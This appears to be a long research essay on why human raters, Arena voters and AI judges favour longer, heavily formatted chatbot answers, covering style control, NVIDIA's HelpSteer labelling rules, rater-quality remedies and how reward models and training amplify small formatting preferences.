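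An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Scale AI's version of style control combines all formatting into one count, and also controls for loading time and which model the user was already talking to. Scale AI doesn't give the coefficients in its report, but says that users preferred longer, more heavily formatted answers.

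Length and formatting affect models' ranks differently. Adjusting for length dropped Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th, while adjusting for formatting raised it to 3rd. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text because of how its API worked, rose from 9th to 5th after the adjustment for formatting, but returned to 9th with all the adjustments combined.

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they associate the wait with more careful thinking, which would be a form of the effort heuristic. Slow answers may also be better, since some models spend extra time reasoning, though the versions of Claude with extended reasoning did not consistently beat those without it. One would not expect people in a hurry to prefer slow answers.

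### Do Arena voters read the answers?

Surge AI wrote in an attack on Arena, then called LMArena, that random internet users "spend two seconds skimming" and pick whichever answer looks more impressive. It says the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard are to write longer answers, add bold headers and bullet points, and sprinkle in emojis. Surge AI offers no measurements of voting time, and it gains if developers distrust volunteers, because it sells expert labelling and runs a rival leaderboard.

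A person can read about eight words in two seconds. The average pair in Zhang and colleagues' data has about 350 words, which take nearly a minute and a half to read. A voter who really spent only two seconds would be choosing almost entirely by appearance or at random.

The company's main evidence is its review of 500 votes, in which it disagreed with 52%. In one example, the winning answer described a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan has little more than half the area. But if 52% were typical, Arena votes would agree with a careful judge no more often than coin tosses would. The figure depends heavily on which votes the company chose and how it counted ties. Ordinary raters also disagree often, and two PreferRead participants chose differently 41% of the time.

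*chatbot arena analysis* (Liu, 2026) tested how well a program could predict about 98,000 Arena votes from eleven measures of style, including word count, bold text, bullets and hedging. Given one win and one loss at random, the program ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the best predictor, and more bullets were associated with a slightly lower chance of winning. If most voters judged by appearance and had similar tastes, the predictions should have been more accurate. Appearance evidently has some influence, but votes depend mostly on other factors. Random clicking would also make votes hard to predict, so the result does not prove that voters read the answers.

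Liu also looked at models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Style still predicted the winner 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% for the models' identity. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models goes too far. An accuracy of 58.5% is not much better than guessing, and choosing models with similar win rates guarantees that identity will predict little. Two models with equal win rates can also write answers of very different quality to a particular prompt.

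The French votes offer better evidence that voters read the answers. Each standard deviation of additional vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a stronger association than for bold. The measure counts the different words in each stretch of 50 words, so it is nearly unrelated to total length, and nobody can judge it at a glance. Varied vocabulary may just accompany specific, well-informed answers, but voters would still have to read the answers to notice that quality.

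Bold also mattered less in longer conversations. After accounting for length and language, one standard deviation more bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, and 3.1% higher odds when they voted after two or more. *What Wins a Vote?* hypothesizes that voters who have watched a model follow instructions and respond to corrections no longer need layout as a cue, but cautions that users choose whether to continue and that the number of turns does not measure attention.

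The way the study counts bold may also have reduced the figure. It adds up bold phrases over the whole conversation, so a lead of ten phrases is a smaller relative difference after five answers than after one. Consistent with this, the association hardly changed for vocabulary variety, which does not accumulate. But length also accumulates, and its association fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, so counting is unlikely to explain the whole drop for bold.

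Huang and colleagues checked voting time, though on their own site rather than Arena. They accepted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, and excluded browsers that mostly failed this test. In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed all the checks, and in the second, 1,319 of 1,444 did. So at most 23% of votes in the first round and 9% in the second were too fast, and some of the rejected votes failed for other reasons. Visitors to a research conference may be more patient than the average Arena voter, but if they had typically voted after two seconds, far more votes would have been rejected.

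The list coefficients in both rounds come from the votes that passed. They are larger than Arena's, so discarding the fastest votes evidently doesn't eliminate the association between lists and winning. Voters may still have skimmed, because a person can have enough time to read two answers and not read them.

Arena's main public response to concerns about formatting has been style control, which Huang and colleagues say has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. It can penalize a model for the features that Surge AI complains about. Chen and colleagues found that an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Surge AI says Meta tuned for the leaderboard, lost places after they adjusted for style and tone. But if a voter picks a false answer because it sounds confident, the adjustment cannot detect that the answer is false.

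### What the adjustment can separate

When voters have no time limit, their preference for formatting could come from skimming, from the usefulness of formatting, or from better models formatting more. Style control helps with the last explanation because it gives each model its own score. In the French votes, one standard deviation more bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning before the analysis accounted for which model wrote each answer, and 11.0% higher odds afterwards. More than half of the association therefore came from stable differences between models.

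The remaining 11.0% may still reflect quality, because a model's overall score does not capture how much better it answers some prompts than others. The model may add headings when an answer has more content. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct.

Style control cannot separate the effect of skimming from the effect of usefulness. Suppose 1,000 people each compare a formatted answer with a plain one containing the same information, and 560 choose the formatted one. Perhaps 120 of them skimmed and chose it for its bullets, while the other 880 people split evenly. Or perhaps everyone read both answers, and 120 chose the formatted one because it was easier to follow. The formatting coefficient is 0.24 in both cases because the votes are the same. Removing the formatting effect would correct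 a bias if the 120 had skimmed, but it would penalize good writing if they had read both answers.

If formatting only misled voters, removing its influence should bring a leaderboard closer to benchmarks that don't depend on votes. *What Wins a Vote?* compared rankings with seven such benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, and the adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with every one than the original did. For the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. All the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so this is only mild evidence against the idea that formatting is pure bias. A benchmark with short, fixed answers also can't measure how easy an explanation is to use.

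Bold was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning for requests for advice and 34.7% higher odds for summaries, where it can point readers to the main items. For translations, where it has little use, the odds were 11.8% lower. This hints that voters did not treat bold as an all-purpose sign of quality, since they should then have rewarded it in translations too. However, there were only 2,451 votes on translations, the interval for them includes zero, and a simple keyword program sorted the tasks.

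Public votes show that people can prefer formatted answers even when they have no deadline, so the same preference in contract raters' labels is not evidence that their deadlines caused it. A deadline could still make the preference stronger, but comparing contract raters' labels with public votes wouldn't show this, because the prompts and models differ too.

A comparison site could answer part of the question by removing the formatting from one randomly chosen answer in some pairs and recording how long people take to vote. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials of length and markdown, and *What Wins a Vote?* still recommended such experiments in September 2026.

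## Instructions and task designs meant to make raters read

Visitors to public voting sites can judge answers by any standard they like, but raters on an organized project work from written rules. Most projects tell raters to read carefully. Some also tell them to prefer well-formatted answers, and raters who follow that rule will favour bullet points even when they have enough time and read carefully.

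### OpenAssistant's rule on formatting

OpenAssistant's volunteers worked from the *Guidelines* of LAION, the nonprofit that organized the project. They had to read all the replies to a prompt before ranking them, put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and ignore length. But LAION also told them to penalize replies that were "difficult to read due to a lack of formatting".

The formatting rule sensibly required volunteers to mark a reply down for too little formatting, but no rule required them to do so for too much. A separate rule against superfluous details covered padding, but not unnecessary headers on a short answer.

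Suppose volunteers read every word of a set of matched pairs. In 80% of the pairs, the plain version is as readable as the formatted one, and the volunteers' choices split evenly. In the other 20%, the plain version is hard to read, such as a twelve-step repair guide in a single paragraph, and every volunteer follows the rule and rejects it. The formatted version then wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60% of the time, even though nobody skimmed.

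Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score advantage of 0.41. With enough data, a reward model could learn that formatting matters for repair guides and not for advice about bread. A model that learned only the average would score the bulleted bread answer too high.

LAION also told the volunteers who wrote replies to use Markdown for lists, tables and code, and to split longer replies into paragraphs. A chatbot trained to imitate those replies would learn to format before anyone ranked its answers. Writers who followed the rules closely may also have written better replies, so formatting and quality could be correlated in this dataset.

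### NVIDIA's HelpSteer series

The chip company NVIDIA has published a series of datasets that show how one group of researchers changed its labelling rules over time. In the first, *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop models from learning to prefer long answers just for their length. Raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate scores let a model learn that an answer was both long and unhelpful, which it couldn't tell from a single preference label.

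About 200 raters took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. But in the labeling that followed, only one rater scored each answer, so the researchers could not compare raters' scores for the same answer.

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three raters score each answer, and added two more when the first three were more than two points apart on helpfulness. They kept the three sets of scores that agreed most. The vendor, Scale AI, also removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Together, the vendor and the researchers discarded about half of the annotations.

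The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in the first dataset to 0.06 in the second, so the share of the variation in helpfulness that verbosity accounted for dropped from about 6.5% to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the raters less. But stronger models wrote most of the answers in the second dataset, and the average length had tripled, from 497 to 1,493 characters. Extra detail may have stopped helping once most answers were long enough. To test whether the new procedure made the difference, the researchers would have had to label the same answers under both procedures.

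None of the five scores measures formatting, so they can't be used to separate a liking for bullet points from a judgment of quality, though they might be used that way for length.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the next release, went further and told raters to favour formatting. Raters chose between two answers and explained why. They had to prioritise following instructions, then correctness, then formatting and finally clarity. If the prompt didn't ask for a particular format, they were to prefer the better-formatted answer, and the vendor's software had to display Markdown properly so that they could judge the formatting.

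One of the examples for raters compares two correct explanations of photosynthesis. The first has numbered stages and bullets for the effects of light, while the second is in plain paragraphs. In the accompanying justification, the first is slightly better because of its style and formatting, and also because it contains more facts.

Raters could also choose "better" or "much better". A major difference in readability and formatting justified "much better", the same grade as a correct answer compared with an incorrect one. The grade matters because the training method that worked best in the team's tests multiplies the usual loss by the strength of the preference:

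loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If raters grade an answer "much better" because of its layout, that pair counts three times as much in training as a pair graded "slightly better".

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 preference pairs from over 6,400 raters. They moved formatting under coherence and clarity, below overall helpfulness and correctness. Raters still had to prefer answers that were more readable because of "appropriate use of paragraphs, lists, tables", and could choose "much better" for a major difference in formatting. If the answers seemed tied, raters were told to choose the shorter one.

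| Dataset | Raters | What each rater provided | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 1 per answer | Five scores | – | – |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 per answer | Five scores | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3 to 5 per pair | A choice and a reason | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 per pair | A choice and a reason of 10 to 50 words | – | 0.89 |

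The agreement figures are for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and for the choice in the later datasets. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Much of the improvement comes from removing conflicting labels.

Under either set of preference rules, a careful rater who finds the bulleted bread answer easier to read should choose it. A preference for formatted answers in these datasets could therefore mean that raters followed NVIDIA's instructions.

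### How often raters mention formatting

The published keyword counts for HelpSteer3-Preference don't establish how much formatting mattered to raters, though their written reasons might. Wang and colleagues searched those reasons and found words linked to correctness in 49.4% of them, to coherence in 49.5%, and to verbosity in 31.2%.

There is no separate figure for formatting. The coherence group mixes seven formatting words, such as "bulleted", "numbered" and "list", with more general ones such as "clear", "relevant" and "repetitive", so the share of reasons that mention formatting could be far below 49.5%. The group also leaves out "bold", "heading" and "table", and a rater might write "list" only because the user asked for one.

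In the earlier paper, Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the raters' reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference. It classified 13.5% of them as discussing how well structured the answers were, 63.7% as discussing how informative they were, and 19.7% as discussing how concise they were. "Structured" can refer to the order of an argument as well as to headers and bullets, and a rater who discussed structure may not have chosen an answer because of it.

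They also found that only 5.9% of reasons discussed stylistic qualities, and took this as a sign that their guidance had kept raters focused on substance. But their stylistic group covers qualities such as friendliness, humour and persuasiveness, and they counted structure under coherence, so the 5.9% is weak evidence of how much layout influenced raters.

The keyword counts are doubtful. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the earlier paper reports coherence words in 3.5% of reasons and the later one in 66.5%. The earlier figure comes from a subset with one reason per pair, but those reasons were about as long as the rest, so the choice of subset can't explain such a large gap.

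Even an exact count would miss raters who sincerely write "more thorough" without realizing that the headers created that impression.

### Other published instructions

*Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from the data company Mercor, has raters rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and explain any trade-offs. Formatting isn't one of the criteria, so raters have to decide whether a clear layout is part of being helpful.

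*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) instructed its raters that headings, bullet lists and bold text "should not influence your assessment", the opposite of NVIDIA's instruction. The raters also saw the answers as raw Markdown in a spreadsheet, where bold text appears as words between asterisks.

Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose comparisons of structured and plain answers appear above, asked participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses". The request to attend to formatting may have caused some of the preference for structure that they measured.

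Two datasets could therefore show different format preferences even if the same people labelled both at the same speed. Researchers could measure the effect of the instructions by randomly assigning raters NVIDIA's rule or the spreadsheet rule for the same matched pairs.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Projects use several methods to make raters read more carefully. None of the studies described here compared raters' preference for formatted answers with and without one of these methods, so the evidence for each is indirect.

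The simplest measure is to warn raters to read carefully or to ignore formatting. This may not be enough. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, participants skipped more words towards the end of answers even though they had been told to read both carefully. They might have skipped still more without the instruction, but the study had no group that went without it. Raters told to ignore formatting also can't easily correct for an influence they don't notice. Showing them raw Markdown reduces that influence by making bold text and headers less striking, though lists are still recognizable.

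In aspect scoring, raters judge qualities such as correctness separately, which should make it harder to rely on a general impression. Raters for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), like those in Toloka's project, compared answers on five criteria and explained each judgment. Raters who have to explain why one answer is more truthful have a reason to look at its claims.

Raters could also score every quality to match their first impression. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94. Raters may have based their overall judgment on the facts, or they may have liked an answer and scored it high on both, and either would produce a similar correlation.

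In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, earlier questions affected overall scores, so a project meant to reduce the influence of layout should probably not ask raters about layout before they make their overall choice.

Separate scores may also do little for the reward model. Wang and colleagues trained one model on all five HelpSteer2 scores and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model did slightly better (93.0% against 92.4%) on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. RewardBench does not isolate formatting, so the model trained on five scores could still have had a weaker preference for formatted answers.

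Requiring a written justification makes a careless choice more work, but raters can write a short one without reading much. "Response 1 is better than Response 2 because it is clearer and more detailed" is 14 words, long enough for HelpSteer3-Preference, and would fit many pairs of answers. The project's full task also required raters to write 50 to 250 words about the helpfulness of each answer. At 40 words a minute, all this writing would take about 3 to 14 minutes. If the project doesn't allow time for it, raters may spend less time reading.

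Researchers can also check the justifications. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns AI agents and private information, a language model audits each justification and can tag it as based only on politeness, layout or length. The audit can't catch raters who choose by layout but write about something else.

Comprehension questions test reading more directly. For the bread answers, a rater might have to say whether the slices need to thaw before toasting. The question should be about a detail in the text, because a rater could tell from the headers alone that an answer covers longer storage. A correct reply shows that the rater found the detail, but not that it affected their choice.

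Most published checks are less specific than this. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required 16 raters to match the researchers' choices on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs before starting. A practice round can teach raters the researchers' tastes, including any taste for formatting, and people may read more carefully during a test than weeks later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) removed 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other unusual behaviour, but doesn't report whether the removed judgments favoured formatted answers more than the rest.

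An "unsure" option is meant to keep raters from inventing a preference. *PrivacyAlign* has one, and LAION told volunteers to skip a classification if they couldn't determine whether a reply was valid. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) told raters "Do not force a winner" and let them give two texts equal scores.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA took the opposite view and did not allow ties, because they wanted raters to look more closely at small differences instead of declaring a tie. This may work when the small difference is a factual error. But when two answers have the same content, layout is one of the few differences left, and a forced choice turns a preference for layout into a label. Allowing ties would remove some of those labels, but not the ones from raters who are sure that the bulleted answer is better.

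In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent on choices they had first marked "slightly better", so the researchers used only the "much better" ones in later tests. Under NVIDIA's rules, this filter would keep the pairs with the largest differences in formatting.

Flagging fast work requires a record of how long raters took. Some datasets have one, including MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* used. But a fast label may be careless or just easy. The closest thing to a test of this remedy comes from Huang and colleagues' voting site, which rejected the fastest votes. Lists still predicted winning among the votes that remained. They did not publish a comparison with the rejected votes, so the filter may have weakened the association without removing it.

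Hourly pay removes the direct reward for finishing more tasks. The *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) dataset came from 3,603 raters in five countries, who earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on education and location. An hourly rate doesn't protect careful raters if the vendor also sets tight time targets, as some of Google's vendors did.

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) included external workers, who were paid a fixed amount for each conversation they produced with a chatbot, and internal staff, who were paid by the hour. The researchers say that paying per conversation encourages quantity and can reduce quality. At least one automated warning about the instructions on complexity appeared in 74% of the external conversations that internal staff rejected, but also in 60% of those they accepted. The staff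 may have preferred conversations like their own. The two groups also differed in ways other than pay, and both wrote conversations rather than choosing between answers.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Another remedy is to remove unreliable raters after labeling. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much this can change the results on *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. According to the paper's main text, removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

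The appendix suggests a smaller effect. Compared with drawing five raters from the whole pool, removing the less consistent half before drawing flipped 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts.

Even 11% is a substantial change, and it wasn't random, because the more consistent raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Their consistency doesn't make their labels more accurate. A theme can include both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who carefully distinguishes between them can look less consistent than one who rates the whole theme similarly. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

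The study concerns the reliability of labels. Participants rated users' requests and saw no chatbot answers, so the study can't show whether inconsistent raters favour bullet points, or whether removing those raters would make a chatbot use fewer bullet points.

A consistent rater could even have a strong format preference. Someone who always picks the bulleted answer will make the same choice every time they see a pair, so they will pass any test based on repeated items.

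Filtering by agreement between raters has a similar problem. Suppose five raters use NVIDIA's scale, with positive numbers for the formatted answer and negative numbers for the plain one. Four stop reading early and give 1, 2, 2 and 2. The fifth reads to the end, finds a serious error in the formatted answer and gives −3. NVIDIA's method keeps the three most similar labels, which are all 2, and discards the only one from a person who read the whole answer. Because the three remaining labels are identical, the pair also passes the check for excessive disagreement.

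Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agree can strengthen a shared preference as well as preserve it. If three raters each independently pick the formatted answer in 65% of matched pairs, all three pick it in 0.65³ = 27.5% of pairs, and all three pick the plain one in 0.35³ = 4.3%. The formatted answer therefore wins about 86% of the unanimous pairs. Like majority voting, this filter removes disagreement but not the bias that raters share.

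Raters disagree about when lists and headings are appropriate and how to organize them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined samples of pairs on which raters had chosen different answers. Format contributed to 20% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 32% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Verbosity contributed to more of them, 38% and 44%, and a disagreement could have more than one cause.

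Such disagreements are useful evidence that people don't all want the same layout, and filtering for agreement discards some of them. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when chatbots should apply a user's saved preferences, deliberately kept only items on which three raters agreed. As an example of what it excluded, it gives formatting that some people find readable and others find unsuitable for formal writing. This filter makes sense for a test that needs clear right answers, but in training data it would hide that some raters preferred the plainer version.

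Keeping raters' disagreements in the training data may not be enough. In *Diverging Preferences*, standard reward models scored one answer clearly higher even when raters were divided, including when the researchers trained the models on every rater's label instead of the majority's. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to use one layout for everyone.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also suggest showing the same content in different wording to see whether ratings change. A developer could test the effect of layout in a similar way, by showing some pairs a second time with the formatting moved from one answer to the other. Raters who choose by formatting rather than content would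 switch answers.

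## The same preference in labels made by AI

Developers also collect preference labels from AI judges, language models that choose between two answers in place of a person. An AI judge has no quota and receives the full text of both answers. If it also favours bullets and bold text, human haste can't be the direct cause. Haste could still be an indirect cause, because many judges have been trained on labels from people.

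### GPT-4 and early reward models

The first detailed measurements date from 2024. Zhang and colleagues gave their matched pairs to GPT-4 Turbo and several other models. The table shows how often each model chose the version with the feature, counting a tie as half.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic, a language model trained to judge | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
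| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |

These models don't all prefer every kind of decoration. FsfairX nearly always chose bold text and nearly always rejected emojis, and Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in its training data.

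Formatting sometimes outweighed a difference in content. In one example, the question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Two answers correctly gave about 148.5 metres, and GPT-4 ranked the more rigorous one higher. When the researchers added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 ranked it first because it was easier to read. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

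### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Soumik tested newer judges between April and June 2025, using 50 pairs with the same content in markdown and plain prose, each shown in both orders. With ties again counted as half, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 88% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86%, Claude Sonnet 4 84% and Llama 3.3 70%. GPT-4o chose it only 55% of the time, so not every AI judge has a strong preference for markdown.

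It is less clear whether AI judges favour formatting more than people do. On the 30 pairs that two people also judged, four of the five models chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, and the people chose it 57% of the time. Soumik concludes that the models are biased, not simply recognizing more readable answers, but the two people barely agreed with each other, so their choices are a weak standard. In the much larger study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the majority of human judges favoured structured answers about as often as the reward model did, though the instructions had drawn their attention to formatting.

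Tests of the models in use in late 2026 have focused on other biases. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They changed details that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, padding, fake citations and emotional tone. They also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the verdicts that changed between the two runs, so that inconsistency would not count as bias.

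Swapping the order hardly affected the 2026 language models, but it affected all eight typed decision models in the study, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. These models cost about one thirty-seventh as much to run as the 2026 language models, so developers have a reason to use them for labelling.

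None of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues changed the layout, so they don't show whether the newest judges still favour bullet points. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found severe biases of many kinds in most of the judges it tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that model is from early 2025. A researcher could adapt Lukassen and colleagues' method to formatting by sending a judge the same pair of answers twice, then a third time with the bullets removed from one answer.

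### Three possible sources of the preference

AI judges may have learned the preference from human labels. If raters favoured bullets because they were skimming, a judge trained on their labels could favour them too, even if it doesn't skim.

One objection is that GPT-4 favoured emojis and links, while Zhang and colleagues say that people did not. The difference is large if we compare GPT-4 Turbo's choices in matched pairs with Arena's votes, but much smaller if both sets of choices come from ordinary pairs. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares models' answers with a reference answer, and UltraFeedback is a training set that GPT-4 labelled. The table gives estimates of how often an answer with each feature beat one without it, assuming that features appear independently in the two answers, as in the earlier estimate for Arena.

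| Source of the choices | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors | 63% | 58% | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-4 on AlpacaEval | 79% | 62% | 59% | 55% |
| GPT-4 on UltraFeedback | 55% | 58% | 52% | 58% |

GPT-4 Turbo's 86.75% preference for emojis does not rule out human labels as the source, because a model can learn a strong preference from labels that favour something only slightly. People may like emojis a little, since *What Wins a Vote?* found a small but statistically significant association between emojis and winning in the French votes. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 favoured emojis no more than Arena's visitors did. The people who labelled answers for OpenAI may also have had different preferences from Arena's visitors.

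Another possibility is that judges learned the preference from ordinary text, before they saw any labels. Manuals and encyclopedias have headings and lists, while careless comments on a forum usually don't. A model trained to predict such text could learn to associate headings and lists with quality.

The results by topic fit this account. In Soumik's test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions, but had no preference when the task was creative writing. GPT-4o chose markdown for creative writing only about 28% of the time. These figures are rough, with 20 judgments per topic, but they suggest the models had learned which tasks suit formatting. They could have learned this from raters too, since the French voters also seemed to favour bold text more for some tasks than others.

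After Zhang and colleagues removed bold text from a reward model's training data, the model still chose bold in 57.5% of 200 pairs. This is weak evidence that the preference has a source other than labels, because the figure is only slightly more than chance would usually produce. When the team later deleted all pairs with bold text or lists in a similar experiment, the figure was 49%. Any remaining preference could have come from the model they started with, Llama 3, which Meta had already trained to be a helpful assistant.

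A better test would be to give matched pairs to a model trained only to predict text. If it favoured the bulleted versions, the preference could be explained without human labels or haste.

The third possibility is that the wording of the question encourages the preference. A judge asked only which answer is "better" has to decide what that means, and could reasonably count a clear layout. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 instead scored each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average score determined the label. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why UltraFeedback's format biases were weaker.

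The estimates above support them for bold text but not for lists, which won 58% of the time in both UltraFeedback and Arena. The datasets also contain different answers. Only about 3% of UltraFeedback's answers had any bold text, compared with 43% of the preferred answers on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval's leaderboard covers both weak and strong models, and the strong ones may have used more bold.

Soumik tested this more directly by giving the same pairs to the same judges with different instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 88% of the time with the basic prompt and 80% when asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 84% to about 75%. When the instructions also asked for separate scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, Gemini chose markdown 87% of the time, and Claude chose it slightly more often than with the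 basic prompt.

A vague question therefore doesn't fully explain the preference. Headings can make an answer look clearer and more complete, so a judge asked to score clarity and completeness may reward layout instead. ArmoRM has a similar weakness, since it scores qualities separately and still chose bold text 98% of the time.

Step-by-step analysis changed how the AI judges used the text, since they received all of it under every set of instructions. A human rater could also read every word of two answers and still decide by layout. More time would then help only if the rater spent it comparing the content.

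### How a small tilt grows

Whatever its source, a slight preference in the labels can become a strong one in a reward model. In the experiment outlined earlier, Zhang and colleagues took UltraFeedback data without bold text or lists and added matched pairs that favoured formatting. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose formatted versions for each number of added pairs.

| Added pairs, as a share of the baseline data | Chose bold | Chose lists |
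|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.7% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.4% | – | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the team removed any, so 0.14% was at most about 100 pairs. That was enough for lists to be chosen 20 percentage points more often.

The added pairs could matter despite being so few because they were the only evidence about lists in the data, and they all showed the same preference. A reward model can't learn whether lists are good from pairs without lists, however many there are. Real datasets have lists in both chosen and rejected answers, so a few hundred biased labels should have less effect there.

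A reward model can also exaggerate a preference without any artificial pairs. Suppose raters choose the answer with a list in 65.5% of otherwise equal pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these choices best by adding ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 to the score of any answer with a list. The model still predicts a 65.5% chance that a rater will choose the list, but anyone who uses its scores to pick the better answer will get the list in every such pair, even though raters chose the other answer about a third of the time.

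Real reward models are less consistent because small differences in wording also affect their scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models chose the structured version in 89.5% of controlled pairs, compared with 65.5% in the training labels. Part of that gap may exist because answers in the training data also differed in content. People also favoured structure more in the controlled pairs, perhaps because it was easier to notice when little else changed.

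Training a chatbot on the scores can enlarge the preference again. By the earlier formula for the theoretical optimum, a chatbot that originally used lists in 40% of its answers would use them in about 71% if the drift penalty λ were 0.5, and in nearly all answers if it were 0.1. Real training usually stops short of this optimum.

The training method also affects how much formatting a chatbot uses. Zhang and colleagues compared DPO on a fixed set of answers with an iterative version, in which the chatbot repeatedly wrote new answers for the reward model to score. After its first round, on 20,000 pairs, the iterative version used about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did after 60,000 pairs, and it used more after later rounds. A chatbot that keeps writing new answers can keep finding ones that earn the bonus for formatting, so it isn't limited to what it can learn from a fixed set.

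A slight preference for formatting among raters, from haste or any other cause, could therefore be enough to produce a chatbot that formats almost everything, so the chatbot's behavior is not evidence that its raters' preference was equally strong.

### Training on the first half of an answer

If raters often stop reading early, the beginning of an answer should be enough to predict their labels. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the beginning of every answer in three preference datasets, left the labels unchanged and trained reward models on the shortened answers. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

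| Dataset | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |

The first half of each answer was about as useful as the whole, and for RLHFlow it was more useful. The team got a similar result when they trained a chatbot with DPO on the Skywork data. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 24.9% with full answers and 25.2% with the first halves.

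The overall scores don't show that truncation reduced accuracy on some types of question. With the Skywork data, accuracy on RewardBench's chat questions fell from 80.7% to 73.2% when the team used only the first half of each response, while accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. Chat questions are the closest to what raters usually judge. With the UltraFeedback data, however, truncation slightly improved accuracy on them.

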